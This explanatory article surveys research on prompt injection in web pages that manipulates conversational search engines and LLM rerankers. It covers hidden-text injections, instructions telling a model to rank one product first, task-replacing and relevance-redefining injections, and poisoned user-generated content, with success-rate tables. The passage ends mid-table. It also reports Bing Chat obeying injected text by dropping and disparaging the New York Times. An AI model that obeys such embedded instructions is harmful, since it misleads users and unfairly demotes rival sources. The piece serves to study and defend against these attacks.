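# How prompt injection in web pages can change which sources conversational search engines put first

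## How conversational search works and where web text enters it

A conversational search engine answers a question in prose instead of listing links. It finds web pages for the user's query and adds their text to the input of a large language model, which then writes an answer that names or cites some of the pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all offer this kind of search. All the text the model receives for one answer is its context, which includes the instructions of the company that runs the service (the operator), the user's query and the retrieved pages.

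Whoever wrote a retrieved page has written part of the model's input. Usually that is harmless, since the answer is supposed to draw on the pages. But a model may also treat some of a page's text as an instruction, such as one to put a product ahead of its rivals. Security researchers call such text, when it is placed in outside content, a prompt injection. Page owners have a financial motive to try it. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites a value of more than $80 billion for the industry that already works to raise pages in traditional search results.

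### One query, step by step

In an imaginary example, a shopper asks which electric kettle works best with hard water, and a small firm's website has a page about its kettle, the Tarnbrook.

The service first turns the question into searches. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. A model writes several related queries, and the system runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the kettle, fan-out might produce searches about limescale or replaceable filters. The Tarnbrook firm has to guess at these queries because it never sees them.

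Next, the system retrieves pages. Google says its AI answers use the same index and core ranking systems as its ordinary results, and that a page is eligible only if it could also appear in ordinary search with a snippet. Site owners can influence this step as they always have, through a page's wording and technical upkeep. If the search doesn't retrieve a page, instructions on that page have no effect. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026), which tracked daily answers about US home internet and niche business software for 90 days, found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved.

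The system then narrows the candidates, often working with passages instead of whole pages. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment that reproduces the full chain, splits documents into passages and finds candidates with a fast word-matching search. It then passes them to a reranker, a model that reorders retrieved documents by relevance before the answering model receives them. This reranker scores one passage at a time against the query, so the firm's wording directly affects its passage's score. Other rerankers are general language models that compare passages with one another, and planted instructions can influence some of these too.

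Some systems give the answering model only the short snippet that accompanies each search result, while others give it the page's full text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests both arrangements on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. When a system passes on only snippets, a sentence planted deep in a page may not reach the model.

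The system now assembles the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that removes duplicates, checks that the sources cover different sides of the query and favours recent or specialist ones. The software then joins everything together. Pfrommer and colleagues write the result as a single string containing the operator's instructions, the query and then each document's text preceded by a label. A page's place in this string is its input position. The firm controls the words that the system takes from its page and places between that page's label and the next one, but not the page's input position, the labels or the rival pages.

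Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations to its claims, and the service shows the sources beside or beneath the text. *What Drives AI Citations* reports that a model's prior knowledge also affects retrieval, selection and the answer, and that changing the brand names or the order of the sources changes the model's choices. A famous kettle may therefore be placed above the Tarnbrook even if the famous kettle's page is worse.

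The person who writes the text on a web page may not own the site. Across 176 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that user-generated content, from platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23 percent of the web addresses that three open deep-research agents retrieved. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few threads for differently worded questions on one topic. A commenter on a popular thread about kettles could therefore add text to the context used for many answers without running a website.

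### Text that visitors do not see

A browser renders only part of a page's source code, leaving out comments, metadata and any element hidden by the page's styling. A search system works from the source, or from text extracted from it, so it can pick up words that no human visitor sees. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,400 injections on the public web and found roughly 70 percent of them in places that browsers never render.

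Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the system extracts the page. A system that passes along the full source includes the comments. One that reduces the page to plain text drops many of the comments but may keep a sentence that was hidden only by styling. Plain text also lacks the markup that might have shown the model that the sentence was hidden, and Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injected instructions more often in plain text than in richer formats.

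### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and content

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries largely solved that problem by giving the database the command and the data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models don't allow an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates an instruction from a document. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

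Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models to the telephone network. Callers could once operate the switches by whistling, because control tones travelled on the same line as voices. The telephone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Language models still receive instructions and data together in the same context.

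Developers try to separate the sources of text in a model's input with role tags, which label each stretch as coming from the operator, the user or an outside tool such as a web search. They train models to give these roles different authority. A model should use text tagged as tool output to inform its answer, but should not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of the tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then gave the models text that was written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. Style outweighed the tag in three of the models, where the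 classifier put the probability that the text came from a user at 79 to 88 percent and the probability that it came from a tool at 9 to 18 percent.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file through an instruction planted in its input, the success rate rose from 2 percent at the lowest level of confusion to 70 percent at the highest.

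Models do not obey every command on a page. In a related test by the same team, a plain injected command succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time on all but one model, and 26 percent on that one. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to models having memorised what known attacks look like, which would leave them open to unfamiliar ones. If that is right, a request to name one kettle first could succeed more often than a request to upload a file of passwords, because it looks less like an attack. This is an inference, since Ye and colleagues tested for leaked data and forbidden content, not the ordering of sources.

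Manipulated rankings are also harder to detect than harmful output. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a person reading a recommendation usually cannot tell whether something has deceived the model, because nobody knows what the correct order would have been. Filters that look for harmful output don't help, because a paragraph praising a kettle contains nothing harmful.

### Prompt injection and its neighbours

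The Tarnbrook page can serve to separate several practices that people often lump together.

Suppose first that the firm measures how much limescale builds up in its kettle, publishes the figures and arranges the page under clear headings. This is ordinary search engine optimization. Marketers and researchers use the term generative engine optimization for editing one's own content, honestly or dishonestly, so that AI search shows or cites it more prominently. In its guide, Google is sceptical of the special techniques sold under this name and tells site owners that they need no AI-specific files or rewriting to appear in its AI answers.

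If the firm instead repeats "best kettle hard water" forty times, or hides those words from visitors, it is still doing search optimization, but Google's spam policies forbid these methods. The policies also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google made this explicit on 15 May 2026 as a clarification of existing rules.

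The firm could plant a false fact by writing that an independent laboratory ranked the Tarnbrook first of thirty kettles. This sentence contains no instructions, so even a model that followed no injected instructions would be vulnerable to it, and it could mislead a human reader in the same way. The technique can be very effective. In an emulation that left the live web untouched, Zhang and colleagues appended a short recommendation of a nonexistent restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit thread, and the agent's report repeated the recommendation and cited the thread. With additions as short as 13 words to one snippet, the reports mentioned the promoted name in 38 to 51 percent of the runs in which the search returned the altered text.

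A prompt injection would be a sentence on the page telling the AI system to list the Tarnbrook ahead of the other kettles, whatever the other pages contain. The sentence offers no evidence about kettles, so it has an effect only if the model follows it as a command instead of treating it as source material. In practice, claims and instructions can appear together. One template that Khodayari and colleagues found on hundreds of pages describes the page as authoritative and instructs the model to cite it.

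In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user types something into the service to get past its safety rules, typically to obtain content that the operator has forbidden, and the Tarnbrook page plays no part. The techniques overlap, however, and Pfrommer and colleagues adapted an automated jailbreaking method to produce their injections.

### Four things that "moving up" can mean

An answer has no numbered list of results, so a claim that an injection "reordered the sources" could mean several things. The model might select the Tarnbrook's page from several candidates. The answer might name the kettle earlier than before, cite its page with a link where previously it did not, or recommend that the shopper buy it. These changes can occur separately. For example, an answer could name the Tarnbrook first but as the kettle to avoid, or recommend it based on a magazine's review and link only to the magazine.

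Researchers usually measure mention order, the order in which the answer names products or sources. Pfrommer and colleagues turn it into a ranking score. With n products, the first one named gets n points, the second n − 1 and so on, and any product left out gets 0. A model can answer the same query differently each time, and the order of the documents in the context may matter, so they repeat the query with the documents shuffled and look at the distribution of scores. They define the attacker's goal as raising one product's average score by adding text to its page.

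This measure is exact, but it does not show that a source was cited. In the experiments on the models' natural preferences, the prompt asked for every product to appear in its own paragraph, so inclusion was largely settled in advance and only the order could vary. Elsewhere too, readers often infer citation from selection or an early mention. A report can also cite an altered page without naming the item it promotes. Zhang and colleagues, who are more careful than most here, count separately whether the search returns the altered text, whether the report cites the altered page, and whether the report names the promoted item.

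Studies also commonly leave out retrieval. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research on generative engine optimization keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, which isolates the effect of an edit on the answer. Pfrommer and colleagues likewise assume that the search has already picked the attacker's page, and offer only preliminary evidence that their added text doesn't change the page's chances of being retrieved. From such results, the Tarnbrook firm can learn what an edit would do once its page is in the context, but not how often the page would get there.

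### Two papers from 2023

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions where the system is likely to retrieve them and an unsuspecting user triggers them.

Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let the assistant read whatever page the user had open, and the team found that it would follow instructions hidden from the user in that page. Two of their demonstrations bear on the order of sources. In one, "Prompts as SEO", injected text made the assistant produce undisclosed advertising. In the other, they instructed it to give no answers from *The New York Times*. When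 they then asked for a summary of US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary, so the injection had removed the mention but not the citation. When asked about the newspaper directly, the assistant claimed that the *Times* had lost its credibility, and in one session it cited an unrelated article.

Greshake and colleagues ran the Bing tests on local files instead of public web pages to avoid harming other users. They reported what happened in individual sessions but calculated no success rates, which they said are hard to define for a conversation that changes as it goes. Their tests showed that a page could steer a deployed assistant, but not how often this would happen or whether an ordinary search would have surfaced the page.

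Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) studied the same systems from the website owner's perspective in *GEO* and coined the term generative engine optimization. They defined several measures of a source's visibility in an answer. One is the share of the answer's words that fall in sentences citing the source. A second gives later sentences less weight by multiplying each sentence's word count by e^(−p/N), where p is the sentence's position and N is the number of sentences. In a five-sentence answer, counting from one, the first sentence has a weight of about 0.82 and the last about 0.37, so a citation in the first sentence counts more than twice as much as one in a last sentence of the same length. A third measure uses a language model to rate subjective qualities, such as how much the answer relies on the source.

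The experiments used 10,000 queries, each with the text of the top five Google results, and held out 1,000 of them for testing. A language model rewrote one randomly chosen page per query in nine ways, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. On the position-weighted measure, an unedited page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. A more authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3, which the paper does not count as a significant improvement. Keyword stuffing, an old search-optimization tactic, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a live service, adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, and keyword stuffing again lowered it.

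The methods contained no commands to the model, and Aggarwal and colleagues described them as non-adversarial. That description is accurate only if the additions are true. One of their examples adds a 70 percent rise in the use of robots to a page on automation, and if a figure like that has no basis, the edit amounts to inserting a false claim. The pages also cannot all gain visibility at once. When the researchers added citations to all five pages for a query, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent in visibility, while the top-ranked page lost 30 percent.

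Pfrommer and colleagues joined the two lines of work in 2024, with an injected instruction as the edit and mention order as the measure.

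## Controlled experiments on product recommendations

Pfrommer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented their study in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They wanted to know what determines the order in which a model names products when no text has been injected, and how far injected text can change it.

The laboratory experiments used four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22. Newer models replaced all four long ago, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the two OpenAI models. The success rates are therefore not estimates for any current assistant. The definitions and experimental design are less dated, and *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ranking manipulation, later re-evaluated the attack method.

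### The ranking score and the attacker's objective

Each experiment imitates one conversational search. A model M receives a query Q and n documents, D = (d₁, …, dₙ), each about one of n products, P = (p₁, …, pₙ), and writes a response. The ranking score for product pᵢ, if the response names it in jth place, is

sᵢ = n − j + 1

with 0 for a product that the response leaves out.

A product's score, Sᵢ, is a random variable because responses vary and the team shuffled the documents between responses. Pfrommer and colleagues call its probability distribution for a given model, query and set of pages the ranking distribution. It describes how often the product would come first, second and so on if many shoppers asked the same question.

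The attacker can change only one document. Adding a text a to the page for product pᵢ turns the set of documents into

D̃ = (d₁, …, a ⊕ dᵢ, …, dₙ)

where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The added text must come from a permitted set A, which might, for example, exclude anything over a certain length. If S̃ᵢ is the product's score with the altered page in place, the attacker's objective is

max E[S̃ᵢ] over all a in A

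where E stands for the average over the ranking distribution. In words, the attacker looks for the permitted text that gives the product the highest average score across many responses.

Suppose that a search has retrieved pages for eight kettles, and that the imaginary Tarnbrook scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 in ten responses. Its average is 2, equivalent to seventh place. The firm then adds an injection to its page and repeats the query ten times. Now the kettle comes first in seven responses (8 points each), fourth in two (5 points each) and fifth in one (4 points), which makes 70 points in all and an average of 7. The gain is 5 points. No kettle can average more than 8, so the most the Tarnbrook could have gained was 6, and the injection closed 5/6 of the gap, or 83 percent. In symbols, this share is

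(E[S̃ᵢ] − E[Sᵢ]) / (n − E[Sᵢ])

The share allows a fairer comparison between products with different starting points, but it is still calculated from averages. An average of 7 could also mean that the Tarnbrook came second in all ten responses. These outcomes are very different for a firm whose customers mostly buy the first kettle named.

When a response names all eight kettles, their scores add up to 36 whatever the order, so the Tarnbrook's 5-point gain lowers the other seven scores by an average of about 0.7 points. A rival that usually came third might now come fourth, and its owner would have trouble noticing the change, let alone tracing it to somebody else's web page. The kettle that used to come first may lose a lot of sales even though its score falls only slightly.

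### A collection of real product pages

The team built a test dataset called RAGDOLL, with 1,147 web pages for real consumer products. The pages fall into 50 categories, ten in each of five groups: personal care, electronics, appliances, home improvement, and garden and outdoor equipment. The categories include shampoo, laptops, dishwashers, cordless drills and tents.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues built *The RAGDOLL E-Commerce Webpage Dataset* from an initial list of brands and products generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Because the model could not supply working links, they used a search engine to find a current page for each product. They wanted the manufacturer's own page for a single item, so they filtered out shops, home pages and catalogues with keyword rules and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then inspected the remaining addresses by hand. They released the full list of addresses and copies of the pages from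 their experiments. The copies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so other researchers can repeat the work after manufacturers change their sites.

The experiments use a balanced subset of the collection, with one page for each of eight brands in each of the 50 categories, or 400 pages in total. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the product text from each page, and the team cut it off at 1,000 characters, or about 160 words. The recommending model therefore read eight short pieces of manufacturers' copy. The team instructed it to rank all eight products from best to worst and stressed that the shopper would probably choose the first one.

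The experiments used the same request for recommendations in every product category, with no budget or particular need mentioned. This left the model little basis for ranking the products. A shopper who mentions hard water gives the model a reason to prefer one kettle, which might compete with an injected instruction, but the experiments did not test this.

RAGDOLL was large compared with the other collections available. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) point out in *C-SEO Bench* that another early study of ranking manipulation used ten fictitious coffee machines. They object that RAGDOLL covers only five categories, but those categories contain 50 kinds of product. All of RAGDOLL's queries are about shopping, so results for tents and shampoo may not apply to questions about news or medicine, where the model has to combine sources instead of listing items.

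### What decides the order when nobody attacks

A model may rank a product first because it knows the brand, because the page makes a good case, or because the page appears early in the context. These influences are hard to separate on real pages, since Samsung's page always describes a Samsung. To separate them, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page with a different brand and model name, leaving everything else unchanged. Eight names and eight page texts gave 64 combinations in each product category, which the team tested at different positions in the context. If the name matters most, a Samsung should rank high even when its page text comes from an obscure competitor.

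When GPT-4 Turbo ranked tablets, the brand name strongly affected the results, but a weak page could cancel its advantage. On their original pages, the Samsung and Huawei tablets tended to rank high, and one from CHUWI, a much less familiar brand, ranked lowest. After the names were swapped between pages, the Samsung name ranked high with every page text except CHUWI's, which also did badly under most of the other names.

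To compare the influences across all 50 categories, the team calculated F-statistics. An F-statistic divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. For example, the scores for the eight kettles can be grouped by brand name. If one brand averages 7 and another 2, and the scores within each group hardly vary, F is large and the name clearly matters. If every brand averages about 4.5 while the scores within each group run from 1 to 8, F is close to 1 and knowing the name barely helps predict the score. The team repeated the calculation with the scores grouped by page text and by input position.

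The models differed in how much they relied on product names, page text and the order of the pages in the context. GPT-4 Turbo depended heavily on names and made very little use of page text. Llama 3 70B also relied on names, but its product categories fell into two clusters, one in which the name decided the order and one in which the page text did. For Mixtral 8x22, a page's position in the context had the largest effect, with a median F-statistic of about 127. GPT-3.5 Turbo, like Mixtral, made little use of page text, and the team do not count it among the models that relied heavily on names. All four models tended to list a product earlier when its page came earlier in the context, although they were instructed to list the best products first. The influence of each factor also varied between product categories within the same model.

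Pfrommer and colleagues speculate that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 relied on names because their training data were more recent and contained more about products. If so, the preference partly reflects knowledge. If thousands of reviewers have praised Samsung's tablets, a model that ranks them high regardless of the page it is given may be serving the shopper well, and the swapping experiment cannot distinguish such knowledge from prejudice. F-statistics also grow with the number of observations and do not give the share of the ranking that each influence explains.

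*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) measured how much of the variation in rank each factor explained, using newer models and no injections. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash were given lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands. When price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials. But the paper estimated by interpolation that an extra 0.075 stars in its rating was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. In a larger test of 14,395 trials, which varied product data, brand and list position together, product data explained 82.4 percent of the variation in rank, position 6.5 percent and brand 1.2 percent.

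The apparent contradiction with the finding for GPT-4 Turbo most likely arises because the two experiments gave the models different things to read. Chu and Hou supplied ratings and prices that a model could compare directly, and found that the brand worked as a tiebreaker, with its largest effect when the products' figures were middling. Manufacturers' pages seldom offer comparable figures, and the earlier experiment cut them off after 1,000 characters, so GPT-4 Turbo may have relied on names because it had little else to compare. The 82.4 percent also depends on how far apart Chu and Hou set their high, medium and low product data, and would have been lower with smaller differences.

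Other researchers have found strong position effects in newer models, though the models do not always prefer whatever comes first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and review counts. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Within it, GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the third and fourth. The study estimated that if Claude chose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row roughly offset the effect of doubling its price.

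The team then replaced the shop page with a plain text list, which is closer to what a conversational search engine's model receives. Position still mattered: Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. An update to Gemini moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who had adapted to the earlier version would have had to start again.

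*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares the product choices of people and 17 models. Product order changed people's choices by 4 percentage points, and ratings, prices and nudges changed them by 5 to 10. The same four influences changed some models' choices by more than 90 points. Two of the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, responded so strongly to order that a better rating could not make up for a bad position.

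Position may matter less when one option is objectively better than the rest. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed choices with one objectively best option and several slightly worse ones, and position changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. Position may matter more when a shopper asks for a kettle without stating any requirements, because no option is then objectively best.

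Puerto and colleagues tested how a web page's position in a model's input affects how early the model cites it. When they moved one of ten retail pages, chosen at random, to the front of GPT-4o mini's context, the model cited it 2.77 places earlier on average. Moving the page to second position gained 1.78 places, to third 0.67, and to fourth almost nothing. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, moving it to the front gained 1.61 places. None of their honest edits to the page's wording gained more than 0.36 of a place with either model in the retail test. Page owners can influence input position only indirectly, by ranking higher in the underlying search, so these results suggest that conventional search optimization would help an honest owner more than rewording the page.

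### The attack and its results

The firm behind an obscure product can influence its ranking only through the text of its page, because it lacks a famous name and can't control the product's position in the input. Page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, so on this evidence alone, one might expect an injection to have little effect too.

In each category, the team targeted the product with the lowest average score. A second language model proposed text to add to the target's page, and the recommending model then answered the query with that text added. The target's ranking score measured how well each proposal worked. The second model refined the best proposals, and the process repeated until the product came close to first place or the search reached its limit.

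The experiments adapted a jailbreaking method in which a second language model judges whether each response counts as a success. They replaced that judgment with a ranking score calculated by simple arithmetic. The attacker needs to see only the recommending model's responses, not its internal workings. Model fees for the whole study came to about $515, and the researchers note that a company promoting a single product could afford a much more thorough search than they could for 50 products on each model.

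The injections raised the targets' average scores on all four models:

| Recommending model | Mean gain in points | Share of the possible gain | Implied average before | Implied average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% | 2.6 | 6.7 |

Pfrommer and colleagues report the gains and shares, and the last two columns are derived from these by division. For example, a gain of 5.00 points that is 83 percent of the possible gain implies that about 6 points were available, and so a starting average of about 2. These figures are approximate because averaging 50 shares doesn't give quite the same result as calculating the share from averages. By these estimates, the typical target on GPT-4 Turbo rose from about seventh place to second, much like the imaginary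 Tarnbrook. On Llama 3 it finished close to first. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it finished between third and fourth, a clear improvement but perhaps not enough to increase sales much.

Results for individual products varied around these averages. The CHUWI tablet, which GPT-4 Turbo had usually placed in the bottom half of its answer, consistently came first once its page carried an injection. Some other products were harder to promote, and the team acknowledge that the attack did not always work, although the great majority of targets moved up substantially.

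Mixtral's higher starting point probably reflects its dependence on input position. If a model ranks pages largely by their position in the input, and the experimenters keep shuffling them, every product averages near the middle and the least favoured one has less room to rise. This may explain why Mixtral's gain in points looks modest beside Llama's even though its share is 76 percent. The shuffling also means that a lasting advantage in input position can't explain the target's gains. During the search, however, the team saved money by scoring each proposal on very few responses, so a proposal could look good because the target's page happened to be near the front. This noise would tend to make the search less effective than one that scored each proposal on more responses.

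GPT-4 Turbo's result is the most informative because swapping one manufacturer's copy for another's had barely changed its rankings, yet an injection closed 83 percent of the gap. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them respond to anything that looks like a user instruction, wherever it appears in the context. If so, GPT-4 Turbo could disregard a page's product description and still follow instructions injected into the page.

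The experiment is consistent with that account but does not establish it. The team's published examples each combine an instruction about the order with lavish praise for the product and a dismissal of its rivals or their pages. No manufacturer's page in the swapping experiment would have gone that far. The team did not compare the injections with equally long additions that contained only the praise, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the instruction. Length could matter as well. The published injections run to 500 characters or more, while the page's own text stopped at 1,000, so the attacker wrote at least a third of what the model read about the product. The same passage would make up a much smaller part of a long page.

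The team found that GPT-4 Turbo was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they conclude that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. Two models are enough to support this limited claim, since it needs only one example of a more capable model that is easier to manipulate.

They also suggest that future models that make closer use of documents might be even easier to manipulate, because Llama 3 relied most on page text and was the most vulnerable. This suggestion is much weaker, because GPT-4 Turbo made very little use of page text but was the second most vulnerable, so vulnerability did not consistently rise with use of page text across the four models. The search also tailored its injections to each model, so part of the difference between models may come from how well each search happened to go.

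### How far the design supports the conclusions

All these gains depend on the search having already retrieved the target's page, and Pfrommer and colleagues checked whether an injection might push it out of the results. Many search systems represent a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Using the injections from the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the team compared each original page with its altered version and found a median similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.47 for arbitrary pairs of unaltered pages. Nearly all the altered pages had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their originals, while 99 percent of the arbitrary pairs were below about 0.71.

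The altered pages therefore stayed recognisably similar to the originals, but a search engine compares pages with the query. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, so a page whose similarity to the query was 0.70 before the change could in principle end up anywhere between 0.39 and 0.91. The extremes are improbable, because the injection would have to push the embedding directly towards or away from the query. A much smaller shift could still matter if several rival pages have nearly the same similarity to the query and the system keeps only the top few. The arbitrary pairs are also an undemanding comparison, because they can match a lawn mower with a lipstick, whereas the Tarnbrook competes for retrieval with other kettles.

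A small test by Chu and Hou shows how much recommendations can depend on retrieval. They added an embedding model that selected which of ten skincare products to pass to the recommending model. The well-known brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average in similarity to the query. When only five products were passed on, the brand was never among them, so it was never recommended. It was recommended every time when all ten were passed on with identical specifications.

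The same test gives some support to the Berkeley team's assumption. Persuasive wording that strongly affected the recommendations changed a product's similarity to the query by only 0.003 on average, so text can influence the answer without disturbing retrieval. However, Chu and Hou used marketing claims rather than injected instructions, and their system had no reranker.

In the Berkeley experiments, each page also represents exactly one product, so promoting the product is the same as promoting its source. On the open web the two are often different, because a magazine's comparison of twenty kettles is one source for twenty products, and a popular kettle may appear on several of the retrieved pages. An instruction on the Tarnbrook's own page would then have to compete with independent reviews of the Tarnbrook. The experiments included no such reviews because the team deliberately excluded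 third-party pages to keep other influences out of the comparison.

Promoting the least favoured product is a demanding test because the model ranks the seven others above it on average, but that product also has the most room to rise. A kettle that already averages 6 can gain at most 2 points, and the experiments do not show whether an injection would produce that gain. The lowest of eight measured averages is also low partly by chance, so the product would probably score slightly better on a second measurement with no injection. This effect is too small to explain gains of three to six points, but it would inflate them a little.

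Only one of the eight product pages in each category carried an injection. If all eight had carried one, at most one product could have come first in each answer. The seven rival pages also stayed the same from the search for an injection to its evaluation. The model that wrote the injections did not see these pages, but the ranking scores that guided it came from testing the product against them. The laboratory results therefore do not measure how well an injection would work when a slightly different query returns different competitors. A real service may also split or summarise pages before its model reads them, and the team examined this separately with a model from Perplexity.

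The recommending models had no protection against prompt injection. Researchers had proposed several partial defences by 2024. Pfrommer and colleagues cite some of them but tested none, because their aim was to establish that the manipulation was possible. The instructions to the recommending model explained at length why the order of products mattered, but lacked even the simplest precaution, a warning that a page might try to change that order.

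## Experiments on language models that rank passages

In the product experiments, all eight pages always reached the model that wrote the answer. In many search systems, a page has to get past a reranker first. Suppose a search returns ten passages about kettles and the service sends only the top five to the answering model. If the reranker puts the passage about the Tarnbrook tenth, the answering model never receives it. If an injection lifts that passage to fourth, the model receives it, but the passage that was fifth drops out and the model can't cite its page.

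When the reranker is a general language model, an instruction planted in a passage can influence the model's choices. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that two short injections could make such models prefer a less relevant passage in nearly every trial. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with the original code and extended them to more models, other subjects and complete rankings.

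### Three ways to rank four passages

For the kettle question, a search engine might retrieve four passages: a magazine's test of kettles in hard water (A), a guide to removing limescale (B), the Tarnbrook's product page (C) and an article about brewing tea (D).

In pairwise ranking, the model receives two passages at a time and selects the more relevant one. Four passages make six pairs, and the system works out the order from the six choices. The method quickly needs a lot of computation, since a hundred passages make 4,950 pairs. In setwise ranking, the model receives all four passages and selects only the best. The system sets that one aside and repeats the step with the rest until all are ranked. In listwise ranking, the model receives all four and writes out the whole order, such as A, B, C, D. Systems with many candidates apply the setwise and listwise methods to small groups and combine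 the results.

To put the Tarnbrook first in pairwise ranking, an injection in passage C has to make the model prefer C to one rival at a time. In setwise ranking, it has to make the model prefer C to three rivals at once. In listwise ranking, the model has to put C at the top and still produce a properly formed list.

A fourth method, pointwise ranking, scores each passage separately. Yin and colleagues left it out because the injections target comparisons, but scoring passages separately does not in itself protect against injection. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured how often models rated passages as more relevant than human assessors had, in a small study titled *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. An injected instruction in English raised this rate from about 20 percent to 69 percent for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and from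 about 25 percent to 54 percent for Qwen3-32B.

### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Qian and colleagues wrote two injections. The first replaces the task by telling the model to stop judging relevance and do something simpler, which leads it to name the injected passage. The second keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the injected passage counts as the most relevant, whatever it contains. The first requires some knowledge of the ranking system, because the model's reply has to fit the system's format, while the second works with any format. Unlike the injections of Pfrommer and colleagues, both are fixed texts that the attacker doesn't need to test and refine against the target model.

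The main test data came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a programme for evaluating search systems. Human assessors had graded the passages for each web-search query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Pairwise trials combined a more relevant passage with a less relevant one, in both orders. Setwise and listwise trials used four passages, one from each grade, in random order. The model first chose from the clean passages. The researchers then added an injection to a passage it had not chosen and asked again. The attack succeeded if the model now named that passage as the most relevant or put it at the top of the list. The attack success rate was the share of successes among valid replies. Each combination of model, injection, ranking format and dataset had up to 4,096 trials.

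The table gives the success rates that Yin and colleagues measured on the 2019 data with the injection at the end of the passage. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
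|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 76% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3 1.7 | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8 | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14 | 90% | 98% | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32 | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3 1 | 16% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemma-3 4 | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
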